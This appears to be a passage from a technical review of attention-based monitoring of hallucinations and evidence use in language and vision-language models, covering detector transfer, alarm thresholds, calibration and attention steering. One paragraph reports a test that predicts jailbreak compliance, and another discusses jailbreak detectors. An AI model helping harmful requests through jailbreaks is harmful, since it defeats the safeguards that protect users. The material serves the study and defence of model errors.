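Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied this with VisualCoT, a set of questions about images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. Each image token stands for one patch of the image, and a patch counted as evidence if it overlapped a box. Liu and colleagues took the attention weights from just before the model answered, averaged them over the heads in each layer, and compared the attention on evidence patches with the attention on the rest of the image.

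Early layers attended mostly to the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image was weak and unfocused in layers 6 to 11, but in layers 16 to 26 it fell on a few small regions that mostly matched the boxes, even when the answer was wrong. In all six models examined, the deeper layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) had reported a similar result for four older models.

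These are averages over all wrong answers, so they don't show how many individual errors fit the description. If evidence patches got five times the normal attention in half of the errors and normal attention in the other half, the average would still be three times normal.

The choice of layers matters a lot. Liu and colleagues measured how well each layer's attention ranks evidence patches above other patches, and used 100 marked examples to pick the best tenth of the layers. Those layers had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 across the six models, while an average over all layers had only 0.57 to 0.76. (This AUROC is about finding evidence, not about detecting wrong answers.)

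Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), the proposed remedy, takes the attention map from the best layers, smooths it, darkens the parts of the image that got little attention, and asks the question again. Across eight models and four datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.7 points on average. Telling the model to focus on the relevant evidence changed that share by less than one point. The attention maps therefore seem to contain information the models hadn't fully used.

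Two details weaken this conclusion. The largest gain, 11.1 points on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, used attention maps from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting LLaVA's own took too much memory, so it can't show what LLaVA had located in the picture. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. VEA's prompt also instructed the model to use only words from the picture, which could raise the number of exact matches without any highlighting.

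### Text rendered as images

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, repeated the analysis on text rendered as page images, which fits long documents into fewer tokens. Their questions came from HotpotQA, which marks the sentences that support each answer. In the first half of the layers, this evidence got no more attention than the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, it got clearly more, and nearly as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The modest gap between the two cases was mostly in two of the four models, so attention still carried some information about errors.

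They then enlarged the marked evidence to 1.5 times its font size and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again:

| | Right after enlarging | Wrong after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 260 | 55 |
| Wrong before | 219 | 466 |

Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Enlarging the evidence corrected 219 of the 685 errors, or 32%, and spoiled 55 of the 315 right answers, or 17%. (The paper describes the corrected share as 21.9% of the errors, but that is the share of all 1,000 questions.)

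Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model located the evidence but didn't use it. I don't think the experiment can establish that, because the font size was only 9 pixels and a model can attend to the right line without recognising the words in it. Larger letters would also fix a failure to recognise the words.

Surrounding text also lowered F1 a lot. The model scored 67.0 when the page held only the two paragraphs it needed, and 39.4 when the page held eight others as well. This may be why VEA, which darkens the background, raised F1 by less than 2 points on these questions. Enlarging the words that got the most attention raised F1 from 39.7 to 46.9, compared with 41.8 for enlarging random patches.

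### How strongly attention predicts a right answer

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on visual puzzles such as paper folding and mental rotation, where the answer options are part of the image. On 200 puzzles, they measured the share of attention on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. This share correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, or 0.41 after a correction for patches that attract attention regardless of what they show. If the attention shares are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70.

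When the model was right, the correct option got 0.24 of the attention and the other options 0.16 on average. When it was wrong, the chosen option got barely more attention (0.18) than the correct one (0.17), which is not quite the pattern in the studies above. A monitor can't compute attention to the correct option without already having the answer. It could use attention to the chosen option, which averaged 0.24 for right answers and 0.18 for wrong ones.

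Sinha and colleagues also report an accuracy of only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, against about 80% for people. This figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. The model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles, or 43.5%, and a positive correlation should normally make accuracy in the top quarter higher than that. No whole number of correct answers out of the 50 puzzles in a quarter gives 35.7% either, so the correlation is safer to cite.

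In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) showed four open models a photograph together with a document that made a false claim about it, such as the wrong colour for a bus. For each of 2,000 items, they computed the image's share of attention just before the answer, leaving out the tokens before the image because these often act as attention sinks. A low share predicted that the model would follow the false document, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77 depending on the model.

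That is a useful signal, but it applies only when the document is known to be false. This isn't known when a monitor is in use, and following the text is harmless when the text is right. Three of the four models attended slightly more to the image when the document was false, which moved the score in the wrong direction. On Qwen2-VL, the image's share of attention in the last third of the layers rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell from 94% to 44%. An alarm for unusually low attention to the image, calibrated on ordinary inputs, would therefore tend to go off less often when errors were much more common.

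Basavaraj and Chandel also tried a check that needs no attention maps. They asked each question again without the document and withheld the answer if it changed. With false documents, this raised accuracy from 24–54% to 66–82%, but left only 35–62% of the questions answered. When the document was correct and the photograph was badly blurred, the check withheld about half of the answers, most of which were right.

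### Finding evidence, carrying it forward and using it

To answer from a source, a model has to find the evidence, carry its content through the layers, and use that content in the answer. Attention weights directly measure only the first step, not what the value vectors contain or what later layers do with them.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, separated these steps in individual errors using the N-back test from psychology. In this test, the model reads a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. The test suits the question because the evidence is always a single known letter. Gong tested 15 text models with up to 14 billion parameters, found the attention heads that matter most for the task, and trained a classifier to read the answer from those heads' outputs.

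When the models missed a match, the fault was rarely in the search:

| What went wrong | Share of missed matches |
|---|---|
| The heads attended elsewhere | 7–16% |
| The heads attended to the right letter, but their output pointed to the wrong answer | 41–57% |
| The heads' output pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it | 27–43% |

The heads also attended to the right letter in 88% to 91% of the matches that the models recognised. Attention was almost the same for hits and misses, so a monitor based on it would be nearly useless for telling them apart.

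The opposite error was a false alarm, where the model reported a match although the matching letter was one place off. In 91% to 96% of these cases, a neighbouring letter got more attention than the one *N* places back. This was not a sign of error, because these heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurs. They were also off the target in about three quarters of the cases where the model correctly reported no match.

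Gong then sharpened the attention of the top three heads, which raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. (Sensitivity is the distance between the model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in standard deviations.) Removing half of the information about which letters were at the other positions raised sensitivity by 0.60. Other letters were interfering with the decision after the heads had attended to the right one, much as the extra paragraphs may have done on the rendered pages. Letter series are very different from documents, but I know of no equally clean separation of the three steps on realistic text.

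In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect whether a model's image vectors represented both the object and its correct attribute. The probe found both in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for the probe's mistakes, the true shares are at least 77.5% and 61%, under an assumption about how the probe responds when noise covers the object. Raising attention to the object corrected 25% of the errors where the probe had found both, and 12% of the others.

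In the same experiments, a classifier that used attention weights could tell the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.96 on the two models. It was much worse at telling whether an attribute such as "red" was correct. Its AUROC on that task was 0.67 to 0.83, while the probe on the image vectors reached 0.87 to 0.97.

Even if a probe can read the evidence from a model's vectors, the model may not be able to use it. In *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026), a probe read the vectors to detect whether the retrieved passages included all the supporting ones. A modified form of attention raised the probe's AUROC from 0.585 to 0.790, but the part of the model that did the task didn't improve.

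Attention can sometimes reveal a fault in a later step, if the model writes out its reasoning. The reasoning restates the evidence in words, and the answer has to draw on the right ones. *MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer token's attention to correct and misleading statements in Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning on 600 questions about images. When the model received the image, the misleading statements got more attention in every layer measured. When it received a caption or the code that draws the image instead, the correct statements got more attention. Accuracy was also 10 to 24 points higher with these text inputs across the models and datasets tested. A monitor using this comparison would still need a way to identify the misleading statements.

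### The same gap with retrieved text

Models can also answer incorrectly when given the right document. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests question answering over long documents, with a search tool that picks three pages. Even when those pages included everything needed, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 points lower than when it got only the needed pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points, so some recent models are much less prone to this. The benchmark measures citations rather than attention, but a score that adds up attention to the page would probably miss such errors.

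A developer can measure the use of evidence without attention maps. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares answers under three conditions: no evidence, only the needed passage, and the full context. The no-evidence condition shows how often the model already knows the answer. If accuracy is 30%, 90% and 60% respectively, the needed passage raises accuracy by 60 points on its own but by only 30 in the full context, so half of its benefit is lost.

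When a text contains an error, more attention to the error can accompany worse answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) gave ten models questions that contained a false claim. In all ten, average attention to the claim was higher when the answer was wrong, though these averages don't correct for the claim's length. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied routine requests about a text with a factual error. When the model failed to point out the error, attention to the faulty passage was about 0.6 times as high in early layers as when it did point it out, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in late layers.

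Errors in recalling facts from training follow a more intuitive pattern. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) measured how much the words that define a question, such as a song title, contribute to the answer through attention, using the length of the vectors passed on rather than raw attention weights. These contributions were smaller when the model got the fact wrong. The failure here seems to lie in retrieving the fact, which is the step that involves attention.

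### What high and low attention allow a user to conclude

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and that it attended to the right passage for 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended to the right passage | 720 | 140 | 16% |
| Did not attend to it | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 20% |

High attention lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 16%, and 140 of the 200 errors are in the high-attention row. A user can conclude that the model probably found the passage, but not that it read the passage correctly or that the answer needs no review. Low attention roughly doubles the chance of an error, which is a good reason to check those answers first. But 80 of the 140 low-attention answers are right, so low attention doesn't justify rejecting an answer. The model may have learned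 the fact in training, or the information may have reached the answer through other tokens.

These conclusions depend on the two percentages. If the model had attended to the right passage for 92% of the wrong answers, roughly as in Gong's missed matches, only 16 of the 96 low-attention answers (17%) would be wrong. An alarm for low attention would then flag answers that were slightly less likely than average to be wrong.

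Users therefore have to fill in the table from their own labelled answers, with the right passage marked for each question. Most grounding scores would do worse than the table suggests, because they also count attention to the wrong passage as grounding.

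## Moving a monitor to a new model and setting its alarm threshold

If a team replaces its language model, a monitor fitted to the old model's attention heads may stop working. Because the old model wrote the labelled answers, the team then has to label answers from the new model or find a monitor that doesn't depend on individual heads. It also has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, and it needs access to the new model's attention maps.

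### Why head numbers don't carry over

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, such as 3 and 17, together with their matrices leaves the model's output unchanged. Training is therefore no more likely to give a certain function to one head number than to another.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a single word. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, described a restaurant from a data record. The restaurant closes on Mondays, but both models wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", head 13 of layer 30 had a lookback ratio (attention to the prompt relative to the answer so far) near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 head positions, the correlation between the two models' ratios was 0.04. For 104 hallucinated words the models had in common, the correlation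 averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the layers where image attention is most strongly linked to hallucination also differ between vision-language models.

One remedy is to match the heads first. Bar-Shalom and colleagues paired each head of the new model with the head at a similar depth in the old model that had the closest average lookback ratio. This helped only a little, perhaps because two heads can have the same average and still do different things.

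### A monitor that ignores head order

Suppose a layer has three heads with lookback ratios of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and a regression fitted to this model subtracts the second ratio from the first, giving 0.8. In a new model where the same ratios appear in the order 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, the regression gives −0.8. But the share of heads with a ratio above 0.5 is one third in both models, because it doesn't depend on the order.

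LEMON learns a more complex function with the same property. Like CHARM, a detector from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), it treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as links between them. LEMON drops weights below 0.1, merges all prompt tokens into one point and gathers the answer's tokens into groups of eight. It then passes information along the links, applying the same learned function to every head's data. It also uses the probability the model gave each token. Finally, it averages over all heads and layers to score each group. Renumbering the heads therefore can't change the score, and the new model can have a different number of heads.

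LEMON applies the learned function before averaging, so it can preserve a change that only a few heads show. But merging the prompt means the network can't distinguish attention to the right passage from attention to the wrong one or to an attention sink.

### Results on unseen models

The main test used six models and the three tasks of RAGTruth. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on labelled answers from five models and tested it on answers from the sixth. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models for the simpler of two LEMON versions, which never mixes information between heads.

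| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Descriptions from data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratios, matched heads | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hidden states | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CHARM | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The last three detectors depend on positions that have no shared meaning across models, which would explain why they do no better than guessing. Token probability, which needs no training, is the only serious competitor to LEMON. It beat both versions of LEMON on two of Mistral-7B's tasks, including summaries, where its AUROC was 0.71 against 0.64 for the simpler version.

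LEMON averaged 0.73 on the three models whose answers people had labelled and 0.66 on the three whose answers another language model had labelled. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked a sample of the automatic labels and found that the labelling model had often marked supported statements as hallucinations, so some of the gap may come from the labels.

They also applied the trained monitors to ten other models that answered questions from memory. LEMON averaged 0.68 and token probability 0.54. LEMON's scores on individual models ranged from 0.55 on Phi-4-mini, where token probability scored higher (0.60), to 0.79 on SmolLM2-1.7B. Each of these figures is based on 100 answers or fewer.

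The jailbreak test measured whether LEMON could predict from the prompt alone that a model would comply with a harmful request. LEMON averaged 0.63, and the version that mixes information between heads averaged 0.65. A simple measure of attention to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, reached 0.59. On Mistral-Nemo, both versions of LEMON scored below 0.58. Every request ended with the same attack string, so the test did not cover other kinds of jailbreak.

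Together these tests cover 16 models and six datasets, though no model was tested on all six. The models have between 135 million and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 to 2025.

### What attention adds, and the missing length control

LEMON receives token probabilities as well as attention weights. Its average AUROC was 0.694 when trained on both, 0.645 when trained on the probabilities alone, and 0.656 when trained without the probabilities. Training a network on the probabilities therefore accounts for about half of LEMON's lead over raw token probability, and adding attention accounts for the other half.

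Bar-Shalom and colleagues report no baseline that uses only answer length or word position. This matters because the network has information about where in the answer each group of tokens comes. On RAGTruth's questions, Volodichev and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72 from answer length alone, though they scored whole answers rather than groups of tokens, so the figure isn't directly comparable with LEMON's. The version trained on probabilities alone is a partial control, since it probably had the same information about position. But attention weights also change as an answer grows, so some of the remaining gain could still come from length.

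LEMON is most useful to a team that has no labels for its new model. With ten labelled answers, a regression on LEMON's internal features scored 0.02 higher than one on lookback ratios. With more labels, the two did about equally well.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 20% of the right answers. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones, so 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, are for wrong answers.

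If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.88, higher than that of most attention scores. The next table shows how it performs at stricter thresholds and how a monitor with LEMON's average AUROC would perform, again assuming that 5% of answers are wrong.

| Right answers flagged | Errors caught (AUROC 0.88) | Alarms that are real | Errors caught (AUROC 0.69) | Alarms that are real |
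|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 44% | 10% |
| 5% | 52% | 35% | 17% | 15% |
| 1% | 26% | 58% | 5% | 22% |

The first row can still help human reviewers. They would find 40 errors in the 230 flagged answers, compared with about 12 in 230 answers picked at random. But a product that blocked every flagged answer would withhold almost five right answers for each wrong one.

With real scores, a monitor can do worse than the normal curves suggest. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read hidden states or gradients rather than attention. One detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on one attack against Llama-2-7B. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 11% of the attacks, but at one that flagged 7.6%, it caught all of them. The other 89% of attacks had scores between these two thresholds, which AUROC doesn't reveal.

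The same problem affects rankings of detectors. On RAGTruth's questions, where 18% of the test answers were hallucinated, Volodichev and colleagues compared a fitted detector with a language model prompted to judge the answers. The prompted model had the higher AUROC (0.91 against 0.87) but the lower F1 (0.62 against 0.64). Even with an F1 of 0.64, if precision and recall were equal, more than a third of the alarms would be false and the detector would miss more than a third of the hallucinated answers. Benchmarks such as *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 hallucination detectors, use AUROC as their main measure, so their rankings may not show which detector gives the most useful alarms.

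### The labelled data a threshold needs

A developer can limit false alarms using only answers the model got right. For a 5% false alarm rate, the developer scores 200 right answers and sets the threshold so that ten score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that with a sample of this size, the rate on new text of the same kind could reach about 9% by chance. For a 1% rate, only two of the 200 would score above the threshold, so a sample of 1,000 or more is safer.

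To measure what share of errors the monitor catches, a developer needs examples of wrong answers, which are rarer than correct ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, the developer has to label about 2,000 to find 100 errors. A measured catch rate of 80% then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. At the same error rate, the 50 to 100 labelled examples that Dahlem and colleagues recommend would contain only about three to five errors, too few to set a strict alarm threshold.

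Automatic labelling saves human effort but is risky when errors are rare. Suppose the labelling model correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it marks 45 of those 50 as wrong, along with 95 of the 950 correct answers. About two thirds of the "errors" in the test set are therefore labelling mistakes. A developer can reduce these mistakes by having people check every answer that the labelling model marks as wrong.

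The text used to set the threshold also has to resemble the text the monitor will be used on. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2-7B it lowered the share of attacks caught from 97% to 57%.

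### Reading a score as a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is wrong, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are errors. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. A monitor that gives every answer a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated when 5% of answers are wrong, but its AUROC is 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), a method with an average calibration error of 0.08 had an AUROC of 0.53, while a worse-calibrated method, with an error of 0.37, had an AUROC of 0.64.

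Fitted monitors are often badly calibrated because of how developers train them. Volodichev and colleagues, for example, weight the training data so that right and wrong answers count equally. A score of 0.8 from such a monitor means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is wrong when half of all answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the same score means odds of about 0.21 to 1 (4 × 0.05/0.95), or a 17% chance of error, so a product that displayed "80% likely to be wrong" would mislead its users.

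To convert a monitor's scores into estimated error rates, a developer can group labelled answers by score and count the errors in each group, or fit a curve from scores to error rates. A curve that always rises leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't help the monitor tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Stopping an answer partway

LEMON scores an answer as the model writes it, so software can stop the model at the first alarm and show the user only the text before that point. Bar-Shalom and colleagues call this selective generation. Lowering the alarm threshold removes more hallucinated text but also cuts off more good text.

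With Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth's questions, a LEMON threshold that let through 90% of the text cut the share of hallucinated text by more than 43% and left 73% of the answers whole. LEMON also had its highest AUROC (0.85) on this model and task, so other combinations would gain less. Averaged over all thresholds, models and tasks, about 8.9% of the text let through was hallucinated with LEMON, compared with 12.3% with token probability.

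Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A 160-token answer has 20 groups of eight tokens. If each group independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the software would cut off 18% of fully correct answers. False alarms probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower this figure. A developer should still set the threshold by counting stopped answers rather than flagged groups.

### Getting the attention maps

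FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, works through each row of weights in blocks and keeps a running sum of the exponentials. The full sum, which is needed to normalize the weights, is available only after the last block. By then the method has added each block's contribution to the output and discarded the block's scores. Storing the weights would take 64 gigabytes for one layer of Qwen3-8B at 32,000 tokens.

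Volodichev and colleagues modified the method to recover attention statistics without storing the maps. The extra work depends on the statistic:

| Statistic | Example of use | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt, entropy | Lookback ratios | A running total in the same pass |
| Weight on the token itself or the previous one | LLM-Check, RAUQ | Recomputing a few weights per token |
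| Average weight each token receives | SinkProbe | A second pass over all scores |
| Network of links between tokens | TOHA | Storing the weights of all answer tokens |

In a single attention layer, collecting the first two kinds of statistics increased the running time by up to 30%. With the second pass, the increase was between 16% and 87%. The increase for a whole model is much smaller, because attention is only part of the work and the software collects statistics only for the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, collecting all statistics except TOHA's added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The percentage is higher for very short texts, because the current program adds a fixed delay of about 0.06 seconds.

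This program needs the finished answer, so it can't yet raise an alarm while the model is writing. LEMON can, but it has to run the model with slower attention software. It added 6% to 8% to the time per token with Llama-2-13B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on one example from RAGTruth's questions, which are short, so the slowdown with long documents is unknown.

Some architectures limit what any such software can recover. In sliding-window layers, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A source document outside that window has zero attention weight in those layers, even if the answer depends on it. The program by Volodichev and colleagues doesn't support these layers. All 16 models in the LEMON tests use softmax attention in every layer, so the results apply even less directly to models such as Solar Open 2, where three quarters of the layers have no attention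 map.

### Monitoring a closed model through an open one

Some monitors run a closed model's answers through a small open model and measure attention in the open model. They don't need refitting to new heads when the provider changes the closed model, though the replacement may make different kinds of errors.

Volodichev and colleagues tested whether attention improves a detector based on hidden states, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With the largest model, the hidden-state detector had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.80 on three benchmarks. Adding sink scores from every head raised these to 0.87, 0.88 and 0.82. Attention therefore adds some signal, but hidden states from the same run already provide most of it.

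Even with a fixed reading model, a monitor has to work on new subjects. Another test covered five published attention-based methods. Any fitting used one of six kinds of text, such as medical questions or financial filings, and the methods were then applied to the other five. RAUQ, which needs no fitting, averaged 0.66. INTRYGUE, which combines output entropy with the sink scores of heads that copy earlier text, averaged 0.65. LLM-Check fell to 0.57, TOHA to 0.55 and a simplified Lookback Lens to 0.51. On the financial filings, no method exceeded 0.53, even when fitted on filings.

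A small reader model may also miss evidence that a larger one would find. Only someone with access to a closed model's internals can test whether that model's attention predicts its errors. The published evidence on transfer and thresholds described here comes from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, none released after 2025.

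## Changing attention to test causes and reduce errors

Errors often come with low attention to the source, but this doesn't show that low attention causes them. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated words in image descriptions cluster where the model gives the image little attention. Those words also come late in the description, so word position could explain the link, as it does for much of SVAR's apparent success. Attention steering tests the cause more directly by changing the attention weights while the model runs. The input stays the same, so any change in the errors must come from the intervention. Developers also use steering to get better answers.

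### What steering does to a grounding score

A basic form of steering adds a constant to the attention scores of all source tokens before the softmax. Adding ln 4, or about 1.39, multiplies their exponentials by four, and with them the odds of the source. If the source had a share *s* of a head's attention, its new share is

$$s' = \frac{4s}{1 + 3s}$$

Steering raises an attention share of 0.20 to 0.50 and a share of 0.10 to 0.31. An alarm that goes off when the share is below 0.15 would flag the answer with a share of 0.10 before steering but not after. After steering, it would flag only answers whose original share was below 0.042, so it would almost stop going off whether or not the answers improved.

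Within one head, this uniform change keeps attention shares in the same order, so moving the threshold from 0.15 to 0.41 would restore exactly the old alarms. But steering can change the order of averages over several heads. Suppose two heads give the source 0.40 and 0.02 of their attention in answer A, and 0.20 each in answer B. The averages are 0.21 and 0.20, so A looks slightly better grounded. After steering, they are 0.40 and 0.50, so B looks better grounded.

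Selective steering can reverse the ranking of answers even within one head. If software steers only the answers the monitor flags, the flagged answer's grounding score rises from 0.10 to 0.31 while an unflagged one stays at 0.20, so the riskier answer now scores higher. Steering in early layers also changes the queries and keys of later ones, so a developer can't rely on this arithmetic for a whole model and has to test the monitor again on the steered outputs.

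### The main methods

PASTA, which Qingru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, steers a language model towards text the user has marked, such as an instruction about the format of the answer. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by 0.01 and rescales each row of weights to sum to 1. This multiplies the odds of the marked text by 100, so its share of attention would rise from 0.10 to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues selected the heads by steering each one separately on a small set of examples and keeping those that helped on several tasks. They reported an average accuracy gain of 22% with LLaMA-7B. PASTA needs a user who knows which text matters, and this information is usually unavailable to a monitor.

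PAI, a 2024 method by Shi Liu, Kecheng Zheng and Wei Chen, raises attention to an image. It increases each image token's score by a fixed fraction of the score's absolute size. If the fraction is one half, scores of 2 and −2 both rise by 1, while a score of 0 stays the same. The odds of different image tokens therefore rise by different factors. PAI also uses contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time without the image and makes the words predicted in that run less likely.

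OPERA, by Qidong Huang and colleagues (2024), is closer to reranking than to steering, because it uses attention to choose among the model's candidate continuations and doesn't overwrite any attention weights. It penalises candidates in which recent words all attend strongly to one earlier word. If the pattern persists, it goes back and tries a different continuation.

Other methods change only part of the model. Jiang and colleagues, who developed SVAR, raise image attention in the middle layers by combining the attention of different heads. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that contribute most to hallucinations by switching off each head in turn and measuring how much less probable the hallucinated words become. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 20 most harmful heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention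 as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head. When one of these heads attends too much to text, the paper's method, AIR, multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. AIR also evens out the attention within each of these heads.

### Results that depend on the test

The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions that name at least one object not in the picture. The figures come from AIR's developers and two other groups: Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, and Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*.

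| Method | Yu and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| OPERA | 42.2% | – | 44.1% |
| PAI | 31.8% | 54.0% | – |
| PAI, attention change only | – | 54.8% | – |
| AIR | – | – | 28.8% |
| AIR, attention moved to the image only | – | – | 32.1% |

PAI removed a third of the faulty descriptions in one test and hardly any in another. The two groups that ran these tests used different length limits and settings, and Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs. Each group had also developed a rival method, which it had more reason to tune than PAI. The effect of steering under one set of settings is therefore poor evidence of its effect under another, even on the same model.

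### Shorter descriptions and lost abilities

A description that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name a wrong one. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, PAI shortened descriptions by 22% and OPERA by 18%. If every stretch of text were equally likely to contain a hallucinated object, this shortening alone would lower the share of descriptions containing one from 47.4% to about 40% for PAI and 41% for OPERA. That would account for all of OPERA's improvement in that test and half of PAI's. Hallucinations tend to come late, so cutting off the end of a description could lower the share even further.

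Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of their own steering method, Owl. A stronger boost to image attention kept lowering hallucinations, but beyond some point the descriptions left out too many real objects, and F1 fell. Any report on steering should therefore include the length of the outputs and the share of real objects they mention.

Steering can also harm abilities that a hallucination test doesn't cover. AD-HH, which suppresses attention to text in selected heads, lowered the share of faulty descriptions from 51.8% to 35.2% in the tests by Sun and colleagues. But LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as reading text in images and answering knowledge questions, fell from 27.6 to 23.5. Most of the loss was in knowledge, where the score dropped from 14.5 to 8.2. Suppressing attention to text may have caused this drop, since the model answers such questions partly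 from what it learned as a language model. AIR also reduces attention to text but raised the overall score to 32.0, so the loss isn't inevitable.

There is less evidence on fluency. Lei and colleagues argue that a uniform boost to image attention makes text less fluent, but the benchmarks in their main comparison measure hallucinations and yes-or-no accuracy, not fluency. To check fluency, someone steering a model that writes for readers would need to have people compare its text with and without the steering.

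### Does low attention to the image cause hallucinations?

Yu and colleagues treat attention as a mediator, a step through which the input affects the output. In their causal model, the picture affects the description through attention to the image, and the text affects it through attention to the text. Biases from training also act through both kinds of attention. Nobody can switch these biases off, so they raised or lowered one kind of attention directly and checked each description for hallucinations before and after. To measure the effect, they scored each description +1 if it improved and −1 otherwise, then averaged the scores. If 70 of 100 descriptions improved, the result would be 0.4, regardless of how much each one improved.

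More attention to the image reduced hallucinations and made descriptions shorter. More attention to the text, meaning the user's request and the words already written, had the opposite effects. Hallucinated words also tended to have a low ratio of image attention to text attention. Yu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention causally affect hallucination, and within their experiment that is right. But part of the effect may come through the change in length. Owl's results weaken this objection somewhat. The method compares a version of the model steered towards the image with one steered towards the text, and favours words that are more likely under the first. It reduced the share of faulty descriptions to 26.2% while making descriptions only 9% shorter.

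The experiment still doesn't show that low attention caused the original errors. Aspirin lowers a fever even though a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. Similarly, strongly boosting attention to the image may help a model that already gave the image a normal amount of attention.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, dispute the focus on the image. They divided the input into the system part, the image and the user's question. The system part is everything before the image, including the start marker and standing instructions. It often gets over 70% of the attention, much of it on attention sinks. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers, they moved all the attention on one part to another. If the system part had 0.7, the image 0.2 and the question 0.1, moving the system part's attention to the question would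 leave the image at 0.2 and raise the question to 0.8.

They studied yes-bias, a model's tendency to answer "yes" to questions about an image regardless of what the image shows. The table gives results on HallusionBench, where "yes" is the correct answer to 42% of the questions, and on MME, where it is correct for half.

| Change in the last eight layers | HallusionBench, accuracy | HallusionBench, "yes" answers | MME, accuracy |
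|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| System to question | 58.0% | 39.1% | 61.3% |
| System to image | 51.5% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| System to both, in proportion | 53.3% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| Question to image | 47.2% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
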